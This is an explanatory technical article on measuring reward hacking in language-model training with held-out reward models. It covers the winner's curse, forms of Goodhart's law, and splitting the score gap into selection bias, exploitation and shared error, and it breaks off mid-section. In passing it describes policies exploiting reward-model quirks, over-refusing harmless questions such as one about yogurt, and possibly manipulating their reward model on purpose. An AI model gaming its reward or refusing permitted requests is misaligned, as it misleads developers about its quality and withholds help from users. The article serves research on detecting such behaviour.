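# Measuring reward hacking with held-out reward models and the winner's curse

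## What does it mean to score a policy with a held-out reward model?

Reward hacking happens when a language model's score rises but the quality the score is meant to measure does not. The score usually comes from a reward model, a separate neural network that developers train to predict which responses people will judge better. Developers then adjust the language model, called the policy, until its responses score higher. A common check is to score the same responses with a second, held-out reward model, built from data that neither the policy nor the first reward model has seen. The policy's gain is usually smaller on the held-out model, and researchers often read the difference between the two gains as the amount of reward hacking.

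### From comparisons to scores

Each data point is a comparison in which a person reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a language model and choose between two candidate replies at each turn. The choices are noisy. Researchers at Anthropic, the AI company that ran the project, agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A response can also win a comparison without being good. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, that the choice between two responses still carries information when both are wrong.

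To build the reward model, engineers usually take an existing language model and add a small output layer that produces one number for a prompt and response. The number gets its meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the strengths of two competitors into a chance of winning. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, the predicted probability that a judge picks A is

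P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that judges would pick A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The penalty for each comparison, in the form Lambert derives, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen response scored 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored 1 point lower.

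Developers want to raise the true reward, which is the quality that careful human judgement or a verified outcome would show. A reward model fitted to a finite set of noisy comparisons can only approximate it. Some of the model's error would differ if it were fitted to another set of comparisons.

### Two ways to raise the score

The simpler way, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The reference policy (the model before any optimization) writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses values of n from 1 to 405 on 1,000 prompts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used values up to 60,000 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

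The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, and the quantity they maximize is

average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the optimized policy has drifted from the reference policy. To estimate it, we divide each response's probability under the optimized policy by its probability under the reference policy, take the logarithm, and average over many responses written by the optimized policy. The number λ sets how much the drift lowers the score. Bai and colleagues used a λ of 0.001 with divergences that typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically took less than 0.1 points off the score, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Gao and colleagues set λ to zero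 in most of their runs.

Best-of-n also has a KL divergence, which is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is about 1.8 for n = 16 and only about 10 for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning reaches a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how hard the two methods have optimized. The reward model's own score is a better measure for that comparison.

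Both methods raise the learned score, but this raises true reward only to the extent that the two agree. Past some point, true reward may stop rising or fall while the learned score keeps going up, which is called overoptimization. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score no longer tracks true reward.

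### The split design

The most direct test is to save copies of the policy at several points in training and have crowdworkers compare their responses. Bai and colleagues call this the rigorous method, but also "slow and expensive". Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, with delivery typically spread over six weeks. Those figures are for training data, and a check needs fewer labels. But each new version of the policy produces new responses that need their own labels. Gao and colleagues add that the differences worth detecting are often small, which requires more labels.

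Scoring any number of responses with a second reward model requires little more than running it. Bai and colleagues used the following procedure in 2022.

1. Divide the human comparisons into two halves with no comparison in common.
2. Train a reward model on each half. One becomes the training reward model and the other the held-out reward model.
3. Optimize the policy against the training reward model only.
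4. At intervals, sample responses from the policy and score them with both models.
5. Score responses from the reference policy with both models as well, so that there is a starting point to measure gains from.

The idea comes from supervised learning, where researchers hold back a test set to catch a model that has memorized its training examples. The analogy is imperfect because, as Lambert notes, a held-out reward model gives another estimate rather than the correct answers a test set contains. It is also built in the same way, from the same kind of data, as the reward model used in training, and Bai and colleagues caution that the two may fail in the same places.

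Many researchers use the word "held-out", or the same kind of plot, for looser arrangements. Instead of a model trained on a second half of the data, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model that had labelled the comparisons on which they trained the smaller models, so it stood in for the human judges. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, evaluated policies with a bigger reward model fitted to the same preference data as the smaller ones. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) re-scores its policies with one further reward model for each objective, which had played no part in training. These choices affect what a difference in scores can mean. Two models trained the same way on two halves of one dataset should differ mainly by chance, whereas a scorer from another source may have learned from judges with different preferences.

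### Why the raw scores cannot be subtracted

Suppose the optimized policy averages 4.0 on the training reward model and 1.3 on the held-out one. The difference of 2.7 means nothing yet.

One problem is that the training data doesn't determine where a reward model's zero should be. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the model's predictions or its training loss. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the arbitrary constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, since each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt.

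The unit can also mean different things in different reward models. In a well-calibrated model, one whose predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning. But reward models differ in how far their predictions lie from 50%. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were well calibrated, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident, meaning that the higher-scoring response won more often than predicted.

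Two reward models can both rank a pair of responses correctly but disagree about the size of the gap. If one gives the better response an 80% chance of winning and the other gives it 70%, the score differences are the log odds, ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. When optimization replaces the worse response with the better one, the policy gains 1.39 points under the first model and 0.85 under the second. A researcher who subtracts one gain from the other will find 0.54 points of apparent hacking, even though the policy simply improved.

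Benchmark results don't show this, because the usual benchmark for reward models is accuracy, the share of pairs a model ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, stress that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten increases their variance a hundredfold but leaves its accuracy unchanged. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, therefore interpret score margins only within one model and compare models using measures that don't change when scores are rescaled.

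### Putting both models on one scale

The usual fix has two steps. The first, centring, removes each model's arbitrary zero by subtracting the average score it gives a set of responses from the reference policy, so that the reference policy averages 0 on both models. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) does this for each prompt by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt, which also cancels any constant specific to that prompt.

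Rescaling sets the unit of the scores, commonly by dividing them by their standard deviation on reference-policy samples. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) runs the initial model over all the training prompts, estimates a mean and standard deviation for each reward model, and normalizes the rewards with them. Gao and colleagues instead looked for the multiplier that made each smaller model's predicted probabilities best fit a set of labelled comparisons.

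With standard deviations as the unit, the gap has a definite meaning. Write T(π) for the policy's average score on the training reward model, H(π) for its average on the held-out one, π₀ for the reference policy, and s_T and s_H for the two standard deviations. Then

gap = [T(π) − T(π₀)] / s_T − [H(π) − H(π₀)] / s_H

The definition compares changes in scores rather than their levels. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, likewise recommends reporting how far the difference between a learned score and true reward has moved since the starting policy, so that a disagreement already present at the start is not attributed to optimization. Wahi would still report both scores separately, which is sensible because a gap of 0.5 could come from gains of 2.0 and 1.5 or from a gain of 0.3 and a loss of 0.2.

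Here are the earlier figures with the reference policy added. The numbers are invented. The two reward models are equally accurate and differ only in the zero point and unit of their scales.

| | Training reward model | Held-out reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized policy, average score | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Reference policy, average score | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gain in raw points | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
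| Standard deviation on reference samples | 2.0 | 1.2 | |
| Gain in standard deviations | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

More than half of the original gap of 2.7 existed before optimization began. The remaining 1.2 came from the training reward model's larger unit, and rescaling removes it. If the optimized policy had averaged 0.7 on the held-out model, its gain there would have been 1.0 standard deviations, and a gap of 0.5 standard deviations would have remained.

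It is safer to measure the standard deviation among responses to the same prompt, as Razin and colleagues do when they define reward variance, because pooling scores from many prompts lets prompt-specific constants inflate the spread. Noise is harder to correct for. A less accurate reward model has more random error in its scores, which widens their spread, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the gain from a real improvement. Gao and colleagues' method has the same problem, since a less accurate model gives probabilities closer to 50% once calibrated. Rescaling works cleanly only when the two models are about equally accurate, which is a good reason to train them on equal halves of the data with the same recipe.

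Win rates don't depend on the reward model's units. Eisenstein and colleagues report the share of prompts on which the optimized policy's response outscores the reference policy's, and shifting or stretching all the scores doesn't change that share. However, a narrow win counts as much as a wide one, and a policy that already wins on nearly every prompt can barely improve its win rate.

### What a lower second score could mean

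Suppose the scaling is right and a gap of 0.5 remains. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) interprets the gap between the two curves in Gao and colleagues' results as the degree to which the policy exploits quirks of its reward model. Gao and colleagues interpret it in much the same way.

Sometimes the responses themselves show that a policy has exploited its training reward model. In one experiment in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, policies optimized mostly for harmlessness refused to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model wrongly gave these refusals high scores, while the held-out model gave them lower ones.

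An average over thousands of responses is harder to interpret. The highest of many noisy scores tends to fall when the same response is measured again, even if nobody has exploited anything. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it applies to best-of-n because best-of-n selects the response with the highest score. The held-out model also makes its own errors and may underrate a response that really is better. Errors that both models make can hide exploitation, because they raise both scores together. A lower held-out score therefore doesn't show by itself how much of the shortfall comes from the policy exploiting its reward model, how much would have appeared after any selection on a noisy score, or how much exploitation is missing from the figure because both models have the same flaw.

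## Why does the highest-scoring option disappoint even when nothing is exploited?

The winner's curse got its name from auctions of offshore oil leases. Companies submitted sealed bids for the right to drill a tract, and the oil in it was worth roughly the same to whichever company won. Nobody knew how much oil there was, so each company bid on its own estimate, and the winner was usually the company with the most optimistic one. Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell of the oil company Arco described the problem in 1971, in what AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* calls the seminal paper on the subject. They used the curse to explain why oil companies had for years earned so little on the leases they won.

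In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, takes these figures from a review by the economist Richard Thaler, which also describes classroom auctions where the average winning bid for a jar worth $8.00 was $10.01.

A company can overpay like this even if its geologists are good, because it tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Its estimates can be right on average across all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper, gives this explanation. It tested the Arco engineers' hypothesis with a mathematical model and supported it.

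### The optimizer's curse

A decision maker with no rival bidders can also suffer the winner's curse. In 1984 Harrison and March wrote about "postdecision surprise", the difference between what a decision turns out to be worth and what the decision maker expected. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that an analyst who estimates the value of several options and always takes the highest will be disappointed on average. In best-of-n sampling, the options are the n responses and the estimates are the training reward model's scores.

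Write μ_i for the true value of option i and V_i for its estimate. The theorem assumes that each estimate is unbiased, which means that its errors average out to zero:

E[V_i | μ_1, …, μ_n] = μ_i for every i

If i* is the option with the highest estimate, then

E[V_i* − μ_i* | μ_1, …, μ_n] ≥ 0

The proof, as Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out, takes one line. Let j be the option that is truly best. Whatever the estimates turn out to be,

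V_i* − μ_i* ≥ V_i* − μ_j ≥ V_j − μ_j

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than j, and the right one because no estimate is higher than V_i*. Option j doesn't depend on the estimates, so V_j − μ_j is zero on average, and the winner's average overstatement is therefore at least zero. It equals zero only if option j wins every time.

The proof requires unbiased estimates, but the errors don't have to follow a bell curve, be equally large for every option or be independent of each other. For a reward model, unbiased means that if engineers retrained it on many fresh sets of comparisons, the average score of each response would match its true reward. This assumption fails if the training recipe consistently produces reward models that score long answers too high. The winner's score can then be too high because of this bias as well as luck.

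### How large is the overstatement?

In the simplest case, all the options are equally good. If each is worth 0 and each estimate adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, then picking the highest estimate means picking the largest error. The chance that all n estimates fall below a given value is the chance that any single estimate does, raised to the power n. With 10 options, the chance that every estimate is below 1 is 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 18%. So the winner's score is above 1 about 82% of the time, even though every option is worth 0.

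The expected overstatement is the average value of the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler give this average for up to 10 options, and the same calculation gives it for larger numbers of options.

| Number of options, n | Expected overstatement, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
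| 60,000 | about 4.3 |

The gap between the top option's score and its true value grows quickly at first, then more slowly as options are added. Going from 1 option to 16 raises the expected top score by 1.77 standard deviations, and going from 16 to 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues used, raises it by only about 2.5 more.

When some options' scores are noisier than others', the noisiest options win too often. Arbuzov cites a study of Pennsylvania schools in which six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times their share of all schools. A small school's average varies more because it has fewer pupils. Similarly, best-of-n should favour the kinds of response that the reward model is worst at judging.

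The winner's curse is weaker when the options' errors are positively correlated. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each 1 point too high or 1 point too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's score is too high by 0.5 points on average. If the two errors always match, the average overstatement is zero, because neither option's error can be larger than the other's. A reward model that overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount therefore adds nothing to the winner's curse.

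### When some options really are better

The expected overstatement is close to its largest when the options have equal true values. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and the same noise as before. (The original figures came from a faulty simulation and were much too small.) The expected overstatement is 0.85 when Δ is 0, 0.54 when Δ is 1, 0.21 when Δ is 2 and 0.07 when Δ is 3. When Δ is 3, the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time, and that option usually wins without the help of a lucky error.

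With language models it is more natural to let true quality vary at random from response to response. Suppose that quality is normally distributed with standard deviation τ and the noise with standard deviation σ. The useful quantity is the reliability,

λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. As long as the errors are pure noise, it is also the share that a second, independent measurement would reproduce. The expected true quality of a response with score x is then

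average quality + λ × (x − average quality)

Gao and colleagues derive this formula for reward models. If λ is 0.5, a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it applies to any unusually high score, whether or not it was the highest. A student who comes top in one exam will usually do a little worse in the next, despite being just as able. Very low scorers likewise tend to be better than they look.

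Here is what happens to the best of 16 responses when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and average quality is 0.

| Spread of true quality, τ | Reliability, λ | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.97 | 0.39 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.95 | 3.16 | 0.79 |

The overstatement shrinks slowly as the real differences grow. In general, it is the value from the earlier table multiplied by σ√(1 − λ), which is equivalent to the formula Arbuzov gives for best-of-n. As a share of the winner's score, it is 1 − λ for any n. Drawing more responses raises the winner's true quality and the overstatement in the same proportion. So in this model, optimizing harder exaggerates the score more in absolute terms but never makes the responses worse.

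### Why a second measurement helps

Suppose we measure the winner again with a second unbiased instrument whose errors are independent of the first's. The new errors didn't affect which option won, so the second score is right on average. In the third row of the table, the winner would score 2.50 on the first measurement and, on average, 1.25 on the second, which is its true quality.

Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends, in general terms, optimizing with one measure and then estimating the result's value with another whose error is independent. The held-out reward model is meant to be that second measure. A single held-out score is still noisy, but the noise mostly cancels when researchers average over many prompts. The procedure fails if the two models' errors are related.

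A fresh measurement of the winner also can't show whether a better option was available. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies companies that test several versions of a product on random groups of customers and keep the best performer. It distinguishes how far the winner's estimate exceeds the winner's own true value from how far it exceeds the true value of the best option. The difference between the two is the regret, the value lost by not picking the best option. Suppose a response scores 2.5 and is worth 1.6, while the best available response was worth 2.0. The score is 0.9 above the chosen response's value and 0.5 above the best one's, so the regret is 0.4. A perfect second measurement of the chosen response would return 1.6 but would not reveal the regret.

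Splitting the data also leaves fewer observations for making the choice. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, a split-sample method called cross-fitting gave the least biased estimates when the options were equally good, but the uncorrected estimate did best when the options differed by 0.8 standard deviations. Someone who expects large real differences may therefore do better by using all the data to choose.

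### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimizing a measure can make it diverge from the goal.

In the regressional form, which is the one described so far, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably not as good as the best player, who may be much shorter. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable for any inexact measure.

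In the extremal form, selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk. This can happen because a model was only approximately right and gets less accurate further out. It can also happen because the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was designed for. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on responses where the longer ones were always better. It would keep rewarding length past the point where length helps.

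The causal form arises when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Basketball players are tall, but practising basketball does not make anyone taller. A teacher who raises the grades on a test has not taught the students anything. For language models, Gao and colleagues suppose that long answers tend to be good because informative answers tend to be long. A policy could then learn to write longer answers without adding information.

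The adversarial form involves another agent with its own goals, such as an aspiring player who lies about his height. A policy that deliberately manipulated its reward model would be an example. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, but warned that more capable systems might, and that the trends they had measured could then no longer hold.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* places the winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and regression to the mean under the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which it calls by far the most benign of the four forms. When noise is the only problem, the highest-scoring option is still the best bet, but one should expect less from it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian statistics can shrink the estimate to a realistic size.

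People usually use "reward hacking" to mean one of the other three forms, most often the extremal one. The policy finds a kind of response that the reward model scores too highly, and further optimization produces more of it. Gao and colleagues saw true reward, as measured by their gold model, rise and then fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. Normally distributed noise can't produce it, for the reason given above.

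### Where the line is disputed

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to calling the regressional form Goodhart's law, because the original law doesn't seem to be about noise and any definition wide enough to include noise becomes very broad. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) attributes reward hacking in best-of-n to the winner's curse, although the taxonomy separates the two. Yet it defines hacking as a fall in true reward while the training score keeps rising, and the textbook winner's curse never causes such a fall.

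The textbook form of the winner's curse assumes that very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) varies the distribution of the error in the same basic model, where the measure is the goal plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, the damage is slight. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large differences in the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scorers.

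Suppose a reward model scores every response perfectly, except that one response in a thousand, at random, gets 100 extra points. True quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 responses then has an average true quality of 2.27, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 has an average of only 1.37. This is because there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 responses has the bonus, and a response with the bonus outscores all those without it, however poor it is.

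Under Khalaf and colleagues' definition, this is reward hacking, since true reward fell as the score rose. But the policy did not exploit the error. All 1,000 responses came from the reference policy, and any of its responses with an equally high score would disappoint just as much. Comparing responses with equally high-scoring ones from the reference policy is a better test for reward hacking, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the noise.

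Causal Goodhart affects best-of-n and reinforcement learning differently. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, it disappears if one only samples cases with a high score instead of acting to raise the score. Best-of-n only samples, so if the reference policy's long answers tend to be informative, the long answers that best-of-n picks will tend to be informative too. Reinforcement learning changes how the policy writes, so the trained policy's long answers can be worse than equally high-scoring ones from the reference policy.

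## How does the gap divide into selection bias, exploitation and shared error?

We can break each reward score into parts and work out what optimization does to each part. This lets us separate the ordinary effect of selecting on a noisy score from exploitation, and both from the errors that the two reward models share.

### The parts of a reward score

If engineers repeated the same training recipe many times, each time with a fresh sample of comparisons from the same source, the resulting reward models would differ a little. The shared error on a response is the difference between the average score these models give it and its true reward. The split-specific error of one model is the difference between its own score and that average.

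Let T be the score from the training reward model and H the score from the held-out one, with both models on one scale. For a response y to a prompt x,

T(x, y) = R(x, y) + S(x, y) + e_T(x, y)

H(x, y) = R(x, y) + S(x, y) + e_H(x, y)

Here R is the true reward, S is the shared error, and e_T and e_H are the split-specific errors. For any fixed response, each split-specific error averages to zero over the samples of comparisons that its model might have learned from. The two errors are independent because the models learned from separate comparisons.

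Suppose the people who judged the comparisons tend to prefer long answers. Every model trained by the recipe will then overrate length, which is shared error. Suppose also that answers with bulleted lists happened to win unusually often in the training model's half of the data. That model will overrate lists, which is split-specific error because a model trained on the other half would not be expected to do the same.

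Whether an error counts as shared or split-specific depends on what changes from one repetition to the next. If every reward model starts from the same pretrained language model, any quirks it passes on are shared error. Some of those quirks would become split-specific if the engineers used a different pretrained model each time.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides a learned reward into true acceptability and a spurious part, and shows that optimization can amplify the spurious part. Interpreting a gap requires a third component, because a second reward model can reveal only the errors on which the two models differ.

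### Why shared error never appears in the gap

Write Δ for the optimized policy's average minus the reference policy's average. The policy's gains on the two models are

gain on T = ΔR + ΔS + Δe_T

gain on H = ΔR + ΔS + Δe_H

and subtracting one from the other leaves

gap = Δe_T − Δe_H

True reward and shared error cancel exactly in the gap. The term Δe_H is zero on average, because nobody used the held-out data to build the policy. The expected gap is therefore Δe_T, the split-specific error that the policy gained from its training reward model.

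The policy's gain on the training model overstates its true gain by ΔS + Δe_T. The gap between the training and held-out gains measures only Δe_T, because the held-out gain is also too high by ΔS. A developer who trusts the held-out gain will therefore still overestimate the policy's improvement.

With a single held-out model, Δe_H won't be exactly zero, and scoring more prompts may not remove this error. If the policy has started to use bulleted lists everywhere, and the held-out model happens to score lists too high or too low, the error goes in the same direction on every prompt. Averaging over several held-out models, each trained on its own sample, would reduce it.

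For the shared error to cancel, the two models must also be trained with the same recipe. If the second model comes from another source, its shared error differs from the training model's, and the gap includes the difference. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model defined true reward, so it had no error. Their gap therefore contains ΔS as well as Δe_T, and we should expect it to be larger than the gap between two models trained on halves of one dataset.

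### A benchmark for selection bias

Best-of-n raises split-specific error too, simply by picking high scores, so a positive Δe_T doesn't yet show exploitation. We need to know how much of it ordinary selection would produce. The comparison is with responses from the reference policy that have the same training score. For each prompt x and training score t, define

h_x(t) = the average held-out score of reference-policy responses to x with training score t

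For every response the optimized policy writes, look up h_x at that response's training score, and call the average of these values M(π). This is the held-out score the policy would get if its responses were typical of equally high-scoring reference responses. The gap then splits in two:

selection bias = [T(π) − T(π₀)] − [M(π) − H(π₀)]

excess gap = M(π) − H(π)

The two add up to the gap, and both are zero for the reference policy.

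Suppose the reference policy averages 0 on both models, and the optimized policy writes a response with a training score of 3. Reference responses to the same prompt that score about 3 in training average 2.2 on the held-out model, but this response gets only 1.5. The gap between its training and held-out scores is 1.5, of which 0.8 (3 − 2.2) is selection bias and 0.7 (2.2 − 1.5) is excess gap. Few responses have exactly the same score, so a researcher would group nearby scores or fit a curve through them.

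The matching has to happen within each prompt. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with reference responses averaging 3 on both models, and half are hard, with responses averaging 0. A response to a hard prompt that scores 3 was probably lucky, and the held-out model might give it 2. But most of the reference responses that score 3 answer easy prompts, where 3 is an ordinary score, and the held-out model gives those about 3. A benchmark that pooled all the prompts would therefore predict a held-out score of nearly 3 for the lucky response too, and the shortfall of almost a point would look like exploitation.

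Reward models behave differently across prompts and within them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tested a correction that removed nearly all of the reward models' reliance on length measured across prompts. But within prompts, reliance on length grew in three of four leading reward models on one benchmark and in all four on another. Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, so only the within-prompt relationship affects which response it selects.

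### Best-of-n has no excess gap

Suppose the winner of n draws has a training score of t. The other candidates' scores determined that this response won, but they carry no further information about its held-out score, because the candidates were independent draws from the reference policy. Formally,

E[H of the winner | all n training scores] = h_x(training score of the winner)

Averaging both sides over draws and prompts gives H(π) = M(π), so the excess gap is zero. Breaking ties between candidates at random doesn't change the result. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses the same independence step in a proof about choosing among candidates by a noisy score.

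The proof makes no assumption about the distribution of the errors, which can be normal, skewed or dominated by a few enormous mistakes. It also holds if true reward replaces the held-out score, so on average the winner is exactly as good as reference responses with the same training score.

A formula for best-of-n's average held-out score follows from this. Let u be the fraction of reference responses to a prompt that score below a given response, and let h(u) be the average held-out score at that rank. The winner of n draws has rank u with probability density n·u^(n−1), so

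H(best-of-n) = ∫ h(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity for true reward. With it, a researcher can score one pool of reference responses with both models and predict the best-of-n gap for every n up to the pool's size. The formula gives most of its weight to the top ranks. At n = 64, about half the winners come from the top 1% of responses, so a reward model that is accurate on the other 99% can still select badly.

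### The exact optimum of KL-penalized training has none either

Write β for the strength of the KL penalty, since λ now stands for reliability. For one prompt, define the policy

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(T(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective, the average training score minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀), turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

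The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this standard result as a theorem.

The optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends only on its training score. High scores become more common, but responses with the same score keep the same relative frequencies as in the reference policy. The average held-out score at training score t is therefore still h_x(t), and again H(π) = M(π).

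The same argument shows that any policy whose probabilities equal the reference probabilities times a function of the training score has no excess gap, even if that function isn't exponential. One example is the end point of GRPO, a popular training algorithm that rates each response relative to a group of others. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, found that this end point rescales the reference probabilities by a function other than the exponential. If each response has a fixed reward, that function depends on the response only through its score, so the proof still applies. Their analysis leaves out the clipping that limits the size of each update.

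Exact KL-penalized training and best-of-n are closely related. Khalaf and colleagues run best-of-n with a random n, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. If the scores are uniformly distributed, this method matches the average score of the KL-penalized optimum, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 higher.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, approximated the optimum without training a policy. They drew 8,192 reference responses for each of 128 prompts and weighted each response by the exponential of its score. They measured how the best achievable gold reward grew with the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. A curve based on the square root of the logarithm of that number fitted the results for both the reweighted policy and best-of-n, with an R² of 0.99 for each with the smallest reward model. Neither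 method can produce an excess gap, so any shortfall in such an experiment counts as selection bias.

### What an excess gap detects

For a policy that departs from these ideal forms, the excess gap can be written as an average over reference responses:

excess gap = − average of [π(y)/π₀(y)] × [H(y) − h_x(T(y))]

The first bracket is how many times more often the optimized policy writes the response. The second is how far the response's held-out score is from the usual value for its training score. If the first bracket depends only on the training score, the average is zero. The excess gap is positive only if, among responses with the same training score, the policy favours those that the held-out model rates lower.

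Suppose two equally common reference responses both have a training score of 3. One is carefully argued and gets 2.8 from the held-out model. The other is full of bulleted lists and gets 1.6. The benchmark at this training score is their average, 2.2. The exact optimum would make both responses more common by the same factor, but what a neural network learns affects many responses at once. If it learns to write lists, the second response might become three times as common as the first, which would lower the average held-out score to 1.9 and give an excess gap of 0.3. If it learns to argue carefully and the proportions reverse, the average rises to 2.5 and the excess gap is −0.3. A negative excess gap means that training did better than selecting equally high-scoring responses from the reference policy.

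Real training departs from the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, as one approximate way of optimizing the penalized objective. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) predicts the outcome of training on a new reward from policies trained on other rewards, and warns that limited model capacity and imperfect optimization can keep a policy from reaching the optimum. It compares its prediction errors with the differences between two training runs on the same reward. Those differences would be zero if both runs reached the exact optimum.

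Gao and colleagues in effect compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n at matched scores, though only roughly, because they matched averages across prompts instead of individual responses. At the same average training score, reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap to the gold model. Best-of-n has no excess gap, so this difference suggests that reinforcement learning had one early in training. Reinforcement learning later reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n, so the early excess did not mean it was worse overall.

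### A worked example

Suppose true reward, shared error and split-specific error are independent and normally distributed across the reference responses to a prompt, with variances of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The training score is their sum, so it has a variance of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Best-of-16 raises the training score by an average of 1.77 standard deviations, or 2.50.

When the parts are normally distributed, each contributes to the winner's score in proportion to its variance. Half of the 2.50 is true reward, a quarter is shared error and a quarter is split-specific error.

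| | Training model | Held-out model | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward gained | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Shared error gained | 0.62 | 0.62 | |
| Split-specific error gained | 0.62 | 0 | |
| Total gain | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |

The visible gap of 0.62 is all selection bias, since best-of-n has no excess gap. Another 0.62 of loss stays hidden because it comes from errors the held-out model shares. (The parts don't quite add up because of rounding.) Anyone who interprets the whole gap as exploitation, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* does, would find 0.62 points of exploitation in a procedure that only picked the top score.

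In the previous section's version of this example, the second measurement was fully independent and gave the correct value, 1.25. Here the two models share half of their noise variance, and the second measurement gives 1.87.

The formula for reliability now has to include the shared error, because a retrained reward model would reproduce it:

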